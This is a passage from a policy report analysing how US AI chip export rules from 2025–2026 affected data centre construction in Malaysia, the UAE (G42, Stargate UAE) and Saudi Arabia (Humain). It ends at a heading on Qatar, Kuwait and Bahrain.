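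MIDF's optimism therefore depended more on two other points in its note. American companies were buying chips quickly, so their 7% would keep growing, and many of the new buildings might hold ordinary servers, which the rule did not restrict. The second point contradicts SemiAnalysis, but a later case supports it. The Malaysian company YTL Power had set aside 100 MW of its 500 MW data centre park for AI, and by July 2025 it had turned 80 MW of that into a colocation data centre (TechNode Global, 2025). MIDF attributed the change to a rush for colocation space, so it is not evidence that the rule reduced the project.

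Investors in Malaysian builders were quicker to react. Shares in two construction companies, Gamuda and Sunway Construction, fell sharply in January. MIDF said at the end of the month that industry contacts had reported no major disruption to upcoming projects, according to MIDA's *Malaysia remains key data centre hub despite global concerns* (2025), a report carried by the country's investment agency. (MIDF described the limit of 50,000 chips as applying to each facility. It actually applied to the whole country, which made it much stricter for local companies.)

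The fall in share prices is hard to attribute to the rule alone. In the same few weeks, American companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a strong model with relatively few chips. Both gave investors reason to expect less construction in Malaysia, and MIDF discussed both in its note.

The one documented cancellation is a joint venture between the property company S P Setia and a foreign partner to develop 307 acres in Johor for data centres and high-tech manufacturing. The deal was due to be signed in January 2025 but fell through a week before, after the new chip rules came out, according to Maybank's research arm, cited in w.media's *Malaysian data center growth peaked in 2025*. The timing suggests that the rule contributed to the cancellation, though the partner may have had other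 reasons. Maybank did not name the partner or report that it invested in the United States instead. Maybank also reported that land purchases for data centres slowed as hyperscalers reconsidered their timetables.

TechNode Global reported that RHB still saw a steady flow of good investment news over those months. This is consistent with slower land sales, because a company can continue with a site it owns while it waits to buy the next one.

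The Malaysian government also waited. Its deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said on 16 January that officials would talk to the incoming Trump administration and that existing data centres would not be affected, according to Bernama's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia's Existing Data Centres* (2025). He did not give the same assurance about future sites.

Hong Leong also pointed out that most of Malaysia's neighbours were in tier two, so the rule would not have made them more attractive. A developer leaving Johor to escape the caps would have had to go to a tier one country such as Japan, Australia or the United States, much further from its customers in Singapore.

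### Reactions in the Gulf

The rule changed less for the Gulf states, which had needed licences for AI chips since November 2023. It gave them a published quantity that BIS would normally approve, which could have made a modest project easier to plan. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, for example, had agreed with Nvidia to expand a computing centre in Riyadh to more than 5,000 chips. If these were B200s, 5,000 would have used nearly a quarter of the Saudi cap.

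The cap was far too small for the Gulf's larger plans. *AI chip restriction may slow down GCC data centre boom* (Aguinaldo, 2025), an article in the Gulf business publication MEED, quoted a senior executive at a data-centre operator who saw no viable alternative to American chips and thought China was about two years behind. Aguinaldo concluded that a lack of chips could slow the Gulf's plans, but did not name any project that had stopped.

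By early May, press reports suggested that the Trump administration would replace the three tiers with agreements between governments and named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as likely partners, according to TechNode Global. Both governments therefore had reason to expect better terms, and little reason to redesign their projects around the cap.

### The argument over the rule

BIS's first argument for the rule was that chips or AI models could reach China. It cited press reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. Training the most advanced models takes very large clusters, so BIS argued that it could limit those clusters and leave most trade alone. Companies in tier two countries could still buy small quantities of chips, get approval for larger ones and use American AI models over the internet. BIS also accepted that American developers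 might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead, so it set percentage limits on such clusters instead of banning them.

Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, saw some merit in this approach. He argued that the United States could use its lead in chips to set security standards for data centres abroad while Chinese suppliers still could not offer much of an alternative.

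The Semiconductor Industry Association, chipmakers such as Nvidia, cloud companies and several governments objected to the rule. Industry executives said it would hold back development, and EU officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Microsoft and Oracle, which both build data centres abroad, warned that the limits would push customers in tier two towards Chinese suppliers.

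That warning was weak as a prediction for 2025 but more plausible over a decade, if the caps had lasted that long. In early 2025 a Gulf developer who wanted a large cluster had no alternative, as the executive quoted in MEED said. An operator that depended on Chinese chips would also have been ineligible for validated status, which was another reason not to switch. But the caps were set through the end of 2027, with no promise of what would follow. A government planning power stations and campuses for the 2030s would have had to consider how good Chinese chips might be by then, and the caps would have given it a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve.

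The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in tier two, so Germany could import chips freely while Poland, in the same single market, faced a cap. BIS could double a country's cap in return for security assurances, but a government that considered itself a close ally might resent having to ask. When BIS withdrew the rule, it said the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

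Critics also complained about the administrative burden. BIS had estimated that the rule would add 800 filings, which seems small for a worldwide licence requirement, but filings were a minor part of the cost. The worked example of a 100 MW site suggests that a large operator could easily have paid for the audits and guards. Smaller companies would have found them harder to afford.

The requirement to keep half of a company's chips in the United States fits BIS's security argument less well than the other limits. BIS had judged Britain and Japan safe enough to import chips freely, so moving an American company's chips from London to Texas would do little to keep them from China. BIS noted that some risk of theft remains even in allied countries, but the requirement makes more sense as a way to keep American computing capacity at home. BIS also presented that goal as a matter of national security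 when it wrote about preserving the country's technological lead.

### The withdrawal and the limits of the evidence

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and placed heavy new requirements on companies. RHB expected the decision to ease investors' fears that major Malaysian projects would be delayed or cancelled, according to The Star's *Data centre development remains favourable* (2025). It warned that Malaysia would still face scrutiny if chips were diverted to China.

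The four months before the withdrawal are a poor test of what the caps would have done. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so companies had already planned or started nearly every site that opened in early 2025. Few owners could have moved new sites to the United States in that time, even if the caps had made them want to.

Investors also knew that the rule might not survive. RHB and Hong Leong both mentioned in January that Trump might soften it. If investors thought there was an even chance of enforcement, share prices would have fallen only about half as much as under a rule that was certain to apply. Uncertainty can also cause delays that a firm rule would not. A company about to buy land in Johor could wait until May to see what Trump decided without losing much, even if it expected to go ahead eventually. The slower land sales that Maybank reported may have been mostly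 postponements.

Chips that reached Malaysia before the deadline needed no licence, so other companies that expected the rule to take effect had a reason to seek early delivery. Higher chip imports in the spring of 2025 would therefore not have shown that investors were unconcerned about the caps. In July 2025, after reports that Washington was drafting new controls for Malaysia and Thailand, MIDF predicted a similar rush to import chips.

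The announcement alone seems to have disrupted a land deal within days, while companies already building mostly carried on. This suggests that controls are more likely to affect the next site than one under construction. But because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody found out how quickly it would have approved operators, or whether the 7% limit would have held back a hyperscaler whose fleet was growing every quarter. Above all, the episode provides no evidence that chips kept out of tier two would have gone to the United States.

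BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the country caps and the controls on AI models. It kept an exception that lets companies send chips abroad for development, manufacturing or storage, according to Morrison Foerster. The earlier withdrawal had already removed the caps in practice, but it also removed the only published figures for how many chips a country could expect. Malaysian buyers could keep importing chips without a licence until the November 2026 rule required one for all companies except those with American headquarters or parents. Gulf buyers still needed licences after May 2025, and the number of chips they received came to depend on what their governments could negotiate with Washington.

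## The United Arab Emirates: from case-by-case licences to an exemption

The UAE got more from these negotiations than any other Gulf state. At the start of 2024 its companies could buy advanced AI chips only under a licence, but since July 2026 the main buyers there have not needed one. Work on the country's largest AI campus continued for most of that time, so we can check whether missing licences or unfinished buildings held it back.

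### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the state-backed AI company whose past ties to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei worried officials in Washington. The two companies also signed what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. The agreement binds the two companies, and the American and Emirati governments only advised on it.

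Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licences from the Biden administration to ship AI chips to the UAE. Under those licences it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip released in 2020, according to Microsoft (2025). That is about 6,800 H100s, measured by 8-bit speed. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of Nvidia's much faster GB300s. Microsoft did not explain its conversion, but by 8-bit speed the September licence covers roughly 8,000 GB300s, enough for a 23 MW data centre. The chips had not shipped by early November, and Microsoft expected to send them to its own Emirati data centres within months, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

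Microsoft plans to spend $5.5 billion on data centres in the UAE from 2026 to 2029. At the $4 billion per 100 MW assumed in the worked example, that would pay for less than 140 MW, even if Microsoft spent it all on AI. This approach was cautious because an American company owned the chips and added to them in small steps.

### The May 2025 agreement

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it on ten square miles and operate it with American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its computing capacity would be reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Nearly half the world's population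 lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for American companies to offer them fast online services from the campus.

Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster inside the campus, followed a week later. G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing it, and the partners are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They planned to use GB300s and expected the first 200 MW to start operating in 2026, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), a notice on the Emirati president's website.

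Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). G42 would reportedly get a fifth of them and American companies the rest, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the announcement.

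One year's allowance would have been about 23 times the number of B200s that the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed the whole country until the end of 2027. It was also far more than the campus could use at first. By the usual rule of thumb, 500,000 chips need about 1.4 GW, while the first phase would have room for about 70,000 chips, fewer than G42's own share of 100,000 a year.

Just Security estimated that the full 5 GW could eventually hold up to 2.5 million B200s, a figure that assumes only 2 kilowatts a chip. The rule of thumb gives 1.75 million. Either number is more than eight times the 200,000 chips in Colossus, Elon Musk's cluster in Tennessee, which was then the world's largest.

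The agreement still left unclear who would own the chips used by American tenants, who could access them remotely, what Washington could inspect and how it could punish a breach. Trump's officials also disagreed about the deal. Those most worried about China thought it was too large and its safeguards too weak, while others feared that China would soon offer the Gulf an alternative. Just Security suggested that the first group might try to slow the licences or attach more conditions to them.

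### Licences and deliveries

The licences came slowly. The first permits under the deal, reported in October 2025, did not cover chips for G42, according to The National. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved G42's purchases on 19 November, six months after the campus was announced. The company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department reportedly withheld approval until it had also pressed the UAE to act on its promises to invest in the United States.

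That approval covered about a third of G42's reported yearly share, or half of what the first 200 MW needs. It and Microsoft's September licence together covered about 43,000 chips, less than a tenth of what the UAE was supposed to be able to import each year. Other American companies may have had licences whose size is not public.

The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours the exports, saw the approval as a precedent for much larger approvals. It urged the Commerce Department to publish its security conditions and set a timetable for delivery after approval.

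Nearly six more months passed before the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch had arrived. He gave no number, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). In remarks reported by Ata in *Al Otaiba*, he said more chips would follow in the coming months and the first 200 MW would come online "very soon". Just Security found that G42 had still received only this first batch when the rules changed in July. It is unclear how much of the delay after November was due to the security conditions and how much to Nvidia's production queue or the war with Iran.

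### Which came first, the chips or the buildings

G42 started building before it received its licence. By mid-October 2025 construction was well under way, and the company expected to finish the full 1 GW within three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). In December 2025 it planned to complete the first 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of 2026 (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

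In December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and that the site was entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and backup systems before the data centre takes on its full workload, so the announcement does not mean that 200 MW of chips are running.

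| Date | Chips promised or licensed | Chips delivered to G42 | First 200 MW | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 500,000 a year for the UAE, reportedly; no licence for G42 under the deal | None reported | Announced | Construction |
| October 2025 | First licences under the deal, none for G42 | None reported | Under construction | Construction |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 for G42 | None reported | Under construction | Construction, with chips licensed for half the space |
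| May 2026 | Up to 35,000 for G42 | First batch, size unknown | Promised "very soon" | Construction, perhaps also deliveries |
| July 2026 | No limit for G42 until April 2027 | Still only the first batch | Due by the end of the year | Construction and deliveries |
| December 2026 | No limit for G42 until April 2027 | No published total | Buildings complete, commissioning begun | Commissioning, then possibly chip supply |

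The licences probably did not delay the opening of the first 200 MW. Even if G42 had received all 70,000 chips in November 2025, it would have had nowhere on the campus to run them for another year. By the time the buildings were ready, the July rule had removed the legal obstacle. The war more likely caused the missed third-quarter date, because it disrupted ports and deliveries of materials. However, Just Security cites satellite images that showed work continuing during the fighting.

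The wait may have cost G42 money at Khazna's other data centres. Any with spare power could have started earning in 2025 if G42 had been able to buy chips for them. Uncertainty about licences may also have kept the company from starting more of the campus at once. Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026, five months after the exemption. It could have been waiting for secure access to chips before expanding, but it could also have been waiting for the war to ease or building in stages.

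G42 may not have to fill the first buildings alone. OpenAI and Oracle could install their own chips there, and neither has needed a licence to do so since July.

Khazna is also about to hand over a 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Together, the two sites have room for about 105,000 chips. If G42 and its American partners cannot get that many soon, chips will replace construction as the bottleneck.

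Electricity could become a problem later. The finished campus could use electricity equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### What the July 2026 rule allows

The rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 lets exporters ship AI chips to the UAE without a licence only if the company taking delivery and every end user are exempt, even though the UAE has moved to group A:5.

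| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and grantees | Yes, unless BIS lists them separately |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
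| Any other company, Emirati or American | Yes, unless BIS adds it to the list |

Just Security's description of near-unfettered access is fair for the government and G42, at least until April 2027. But an Emirati state oil company or airline still needs a licence for its own AI servers, so Just Security overstated the change when it wrote that state-backed companies "like G42" could now buy millions of chips. An American company missing from the list, such as Anthropic or CoreWeave, also needs a licence. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis concluded that the rule does not generally ease exports of advanced chips to the UAE.

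The rule sets no limit on how many chips the exempt companies can buy, as Eastland and King point out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. It doesn't include the reported figure of 500,000 chips a year or the four-fifths share for American companies, so nothing in it would stop G42 from buying more than those companies do.

BIS's older view that export rules do not cover cloud computing suggests that an Emirati bank can rent time on Microsoft's chips without becoming an end user. The bank would, however, need a licence to put its own servers in a Khazna building. A developer that wants to avoid licences therefore has good reason to lease space to one of the listed companies.

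The approval for G42 and Core42 expires 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS explained that the two companies would have to apply to keep their status if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean registering a parent company in Delaware, which would be easy, or selling most of G42 to American investors, a major transaction that Emirati officials have reportedly promised. The regulation itself ends the approval automatically unless BIS issues a further notice, so G42 might have to wait for BIS to act even if it had become a U.S. company.

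If the approval lapses, Stargate UAE could still get chips through OpenAI or Oracle, whose exemptions have no end date. G42 would remain the developer and landlord but own fewer of the chips. The deadline is therefore more likely to affect who owns the chips than where they are installed.

When a company applies to join the list, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS must then tell the applicant within five days. The Defense and Energy departments, which help to decide who becomes a validated end user, have no formal role in these decisions. A 30-day review is no obstacle for a large data centre if BIS meets the deadline.

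Exempt buyers still have to follow other export rules, including those on weapons work and prohibited customers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. It expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods covered, and to save $950 in paperwork. Even 50 applications could hold up billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

### The argument over the exemption

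BIS justified the rule mainly by the US military partnership with the UAE. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS said the country had played a key role in the war against Iran. Abu Dhabi had sought such a change for years, but earlier administrations feared the technology would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

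The partnership explains why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but it is little evidence of how safe the chips will be there. For that, BIS relied on the UAE's own export control system. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control groups.

Supporters also argue that the UAE has money and energy to offer and will spend them on American technology. The Middle East Institute expects the country with the most computing power to lead in AI, and concludes that the United States should add to its own capacity by building with partners in the Gulf. Andrew Feldman, the head of the American chip company Cerebras, welcomed the rule as a way to keep allies using American technology. (G42 has sought to buy Cerebras's chips, so he has a commercial interest.)

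When the two governments made their deal, the Gulf was unlikely to turn to China for AI chips, despite claims that it would if it could not get American ones. Huawei's manufacturer was expected to make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, all less advanced than Nvidia's latest, and according to Just Security, Chinese demand alone would exceed that supply. Huawei's first reported deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. The UAE could not have filled a 5 GW campus with Chinese chips, though it might have bought a smaller Chinese system as a hedge. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that his country was not hedging.

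Chris McGuire, a former official in the Trump and Biden administrations, warned that the exemption would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States and slow construction there, according to Eastland and King. As with any foreign sale, whether he is right depends on whether American data centres are short of chips or power. If they are waiting for power, a chip can be in use sooner in the UAE, quite possibly for an American company. BIS promised that the exemption would not compromise construction in the United States, but included no quota to back that promise.

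The two sites that Khazna has finished so far could hold about 105,000 chips. Even if all of those came out of American supply, they would be a small share of the millions that Nvidia sells each year. McGuire's objection would matter much more if the full 5 GW were built.

The oldest objection is that China could get the chips through smuggling or use them remotely. In May 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" because of G42's Chinese ties, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). G42 has since tried to distance itself from Huawei.

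Smuggling is probably a smaller risk than remote use at a site like Stargate UAE, because American partners would notice missing racks of servers, while remote use is harder to spot. Until July 2026 Washington controlled remote use through conditions in the export licences, and Just Security warned that those limits disappeared for buyers who no longer needed a licence. The November 2026 rule has since limited large-scale computing for Chinese customers, but it does not restore the reports and security checks that came with each licence.

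Before the exemption, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was misusing its clusters, according to The National. Such a system could reveal more than occasional reports would. But the July rule does not require it, and G42 could abandon a promise more easily than a licence condition. If G42 became an American company, US authorities would gain other powers over it. In the meantime, BIS has some leverage because it can let the approval lapse at the April deadline.

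BIS has also given up the chance to debate each sale. Administration officials disagreed over G42's licences because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate. Investors gain because internal disputes had caused much of the delay, but those disputes also let sceptical officials demand better safeguards.

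Another objection concerns President Trump's family. Just Security reports that, before G42 received its November 2025 approval, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the stake was 49% of World Liberty Financial and the buyer was the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX. She demanded that the officials responsible for the July rule explain it to the Senate Banking Committee.

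The order of events does not prove that the investment influenced the licences. The administration had other reasons to favour the UAE, and the first approval covered only about a third of the chips G42 wanted each year. But the conflict of interest is serious whether or not it changed the decision, because the president's family had a financial tie to the owner of a company that needed his government's permission. It gives a later administration another political reason to tighten the rule.

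### MGX's data centre in France

Some Emirati money is going into data centres abroad. In 2025 MGX was planning a 1.4 GW data centre in France with the AI developer Mistral, according to Just Security. It would be larger than Stargate UAE and, by the rule of thumb, hold about 490,000 chips, close to the number the UAE was reportedly promised for one year. By the summer of 2026 MGX had increased its commitment to the project.

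The Emirati investor MGX has a regulatory reason to build in France. Like the UAE, France is in A:5, but it is not subject to the special licence requirement that BIS kept for the UAE. MGX can therefore put American chips in a French data centre without the licence it still needs at home. The Diffusion Rule would have prevented this because it took account of where a company is headquartered.

There is little evidence that this was the reason for the project. MGX was planning it in the same months as the Abu Dhabi campus, before the UAE knew how slowly its licences would come. A site in France also brings a French tenant and access to European customers. Just Security describes the project as a way to keep some independence from both the American and the Chinese AI industries, though a data centre this large will almost certainly need American chips.

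## Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states that still need licences

Saudi Arabia shares many of the UAE's advantages for building AI data centres, including cheap energy, plenty of land and a very large sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 its national AI company, Humain, received the same chip licence as the UAE's G42. In July 2026 the UAE rule exempted G42 from needing licences, but Humain still needed them. Humain was already behind G42 in construction by then, so the exemption cannot be the main cause of that gap.

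### What Humain plans to build

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain in May 2025. NVIDIA announced that month that Humain would build up to 500 MW of data centres over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand NVIDIA chips. In November Humain raised the plan to up to 600,000 chips in three years, enough to fill about 1.7 GW of data centres. The new plan included sites in the United States for the first time, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, so only some of those chips were intended for Saudi Arabia.

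Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also planned a 500 MW data centre in the kingdom, according to Business Recorder. Humain is developing an AI data centre near Riyadh with Amazon, according to *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026). Amazon is separately preparing an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia, which was on track in August 2026 to open by the end of the year, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). A cloud region can open with ordinary servers, so its launch will not show whether Amazon has permission for a large AI cluster there.

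Humain has spread its orders among several American chip designers. Fortune (2025) lists a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 MW over five years, a 200 MW agreement with Qualcomm and a partnership with the start-up Groq. These companies' chips are subject to the same export controls as Nvidia's.

Humain aims to reach 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026) cites a forecast of only about 1 GW for the whole country by 2030.

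### The November 2025 licence and the first chips

The licence of 19 November 2025 let Humain buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, worth an estimated $1 billion. That is 6% of the 600,000 chips in Humain's plan, and enough for about 100 MW of data centre capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce was still discussing the security and reporting conditions with Humain and G42 when it announced the approvals.

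The first delivery that Humain's partners announced after the approval was to New York, where Global AI (2025) said on 3 December that it had received its first GB300 systems. Global AI is an American company that is to run data centres with Humain in the United States, and it needed no export licence for the systems. Humain may have added American sites to its plans because it was waiting for export licences for Saudi Arabia, but Saudi Arabia's promise to invest heavily in the United States may also explain them. One shipment to a partner's existing data centre is weak evidence that the controls moved construction to the United States.

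Later deliveries to Saudi Arabia were small. In February 2026 Humain was installing 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*). Its Nvidia cloud opened around the start of September with 1.1 MW of capacity (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*). By the usual rule of thumb for power per chip, that is about 400 chips, or roughly 1% of the number Humain was allowed to buy.

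Humain's AMD cluster is probably much larger. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest cluster outside the United States for inference (running trained models). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected to install 13,000 AMD chips during 2026, according to Middle East AI News. If each needs as much power as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the 13,000 will use about 37 MW. The companies did not publish how many chips were running when the cluster opened in August.

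The November licence refers to the "equivalent" of 35,000 Nvidia chips, so it may cover AMD's as well. Even if all 13,000 count against it one for one, Humain will have used less than 40% of its allowance. Another 6,000 Nvidia chips, which it planned to start installing in the last quarter of 2026, would bring the total to just over half. The size of the licence therefore does not seem to have limited Humain in 2026.

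It could do so in 2027. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain plans to add about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips that summer, subject to final agreements. That would bring its orders to about 40,000 chips, and BIS would probably count each of the faster Vera Rubins as more than one GB300. AMD and Cisco, which makes networking equipment, plan up to 250 MW more with Humain from the second half of 2027, two and a half times what the whole licence would fill. Unless BIS has already approved more chips without announcing it, Humain will need new licences to keep to this schedule.

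About 50 MW of the Vera Rubin capacity is for an unnamed American customer. Even if that customer is on BIS's exempt list for the UAE, the exemption does not apply in Saudi Arabia.

### Contracts and construction

By August 2025 Humain had broken ground on sites in Riyadh and Dammam. It expected to open up to 100 MW at each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The AI clusters it had announced by September 2026 were far smaller.

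Its largest firm construction contract is with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. In August 2026 the two expanded a 50 MW project to 250 MW, worth $2.34 billion, according to *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026). The price is about $9.4 million per MW, close to the $10 million per MW assumed for the site in the worked example, so it probably covers the building, power and cooling but not the chips.

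At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building 100 MW of data centre capacity that they expect to open in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt's original agreement, from February 2025, called for 1.5 GW by 2028.

The biggest plan is a 6 GW campus at Al-Saad in Riyadh. In September 2026, Humain appointed an infrastructure contractor to work on the project while planning continues (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Humain invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre there, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026).

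| Project | Stated size | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia and the United States | 600,000 chips, about 1.7 GW | Announced |
| Data centre with xAI | 500 MW | Announced, no construction reported |
| Data centre with the cloud company Together AI | 250 MW | Partnership announced |
| Space for the cloud company Nebius at Oxagon | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary agreement |
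| First data centre at Al-Saad | 100 MW of a planned 6 GW | Out to tender |
| Al Moammar project | 250 MW | Building contract signed |
| First data centre at Oxagon | 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| AMD cluster | 13,000 chips expected by the end of 2026 | Running, current size unpublished |
| Nvidia cloud | 1.1 MW | Running |

Adding up the announcements would probably count some capacity more than once. Humain has given the same figure, 250 MW, for a financing agreement, the Al Moammar contract, a joint venture with the Saudi data-centre operator center3, the next AMD phase and the site that Together AI announced. Several of these could be the same buildings, with one partner paying for them, another supplying the chips and a third renting the computing power.

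### Why Saudi Arabia is behind the UAE

G42 built faster than Humain even when both had the same licence. Its subsidiary Khazna already ran most of the UAE's data centres (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*), while Humain was a new company. That experience probably explains part of the UAE's lead.

Licences could still have mattered by affecting what investors expected. Unlike G42, Humain had no reported promise from Washington of a yearly chip supply and, as far as is known, no American tenant as large as OpenAI or Oracle. A lender considering a 500 MW building in Riyadh therefore had less reason to believe that the chips for it would arrive.

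Humain also lost some business in 2025 because of the controls. It had sold all its available capacity by August, and Semafor named access to the most powerful chips as one of the main obstacles to its growth. With an earlier licence, Humain might have been able to put more chips in the data centres it already used. But it had only just broken ground on its two large sites, and an earlier licence would not have sped up their construction.

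Finance has been a problem throughout. PIF wants the companies it owns to rely less on its money, according to Hancock, and Humain is seeking outside investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund. In January 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund offered Humain up to $1.2 billion for as much as 250 MW, but AFP's *Saudi's Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* (2026) describes the agreement as non-binding. The first loans did not come until November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). They provide up to $293 million for 25 MW of chips and $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW.

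At the prices in the worked example, 25 MW of computing equipment costs about $750 million, so the first loan would pay for roughly two-fifths of it. That 25 MW is only a quarter of the capacity that the November 2025 licence would fill. Nexithon Technologies sees the larger grid loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The grid loan would also make sense for a borrower unsure of its next licence, because substations last for decades and Humain can buy the chips later.

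Alvarez & Marsal, which sells financing advice, considers deal structure a bigger obstacle than land, power or demand. It estimates that delivering half of Saudi Arabia's announced capacity by 2030 would cost $28 billion to $42 billion, excluding chips and other computing equipment. Those would add about $75 billion for 2.5 GW at the worked example's prices. It also calls the grid connection the critical step in Saudi construction, which fits the emphasis of the November loans.

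Lenders want to see customers before they commit. DataVolt expected to complete a loan of about $500 million for a 44 MW data centre in Riyadh after Humain agreed to take 36 MW of it. Humain also needs customers of its own. Its 1.1 MW Nvidia cloud was more than 90% full in September, but that is little evidence of demand for hundreds of megawatts.

Most of that demand would have to come from abroad. In August 2025, only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor. Humain's planned venture capital fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. This condition suggests that Humain does not expect enough customers or skilled staff to come without an incentive, though there is no direct evidence that staff shortages have delayed any site.

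The xAI project may have lost its customer for reasons unrelated to licences. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since cut the price it charges to rent out its own Blackwell chips, which suggests that it has spare computing power and less need for another 500 MW in Saudi Arabia.

A change of priorities explains less. Humain also develops applications, including a voice-operated alternative to Windows, and a shift towards software could have left less money for buildings, but Powers found Saudi planners moving money and effort towards data centres. Humain kept its capacity targets after the war with Iran began and signed its largest building contract six months into the war. PIF's tighter budget seems to limit how fast Humain can build rather than reflect a decision to do something else.

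The evidence suggests that a late start, finance and grid connections slowed Humain more than licences did up to the end of 2026. Licences may matter more from 2027, when its planned orders exceed the only allowance the US government has announced.

### Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain

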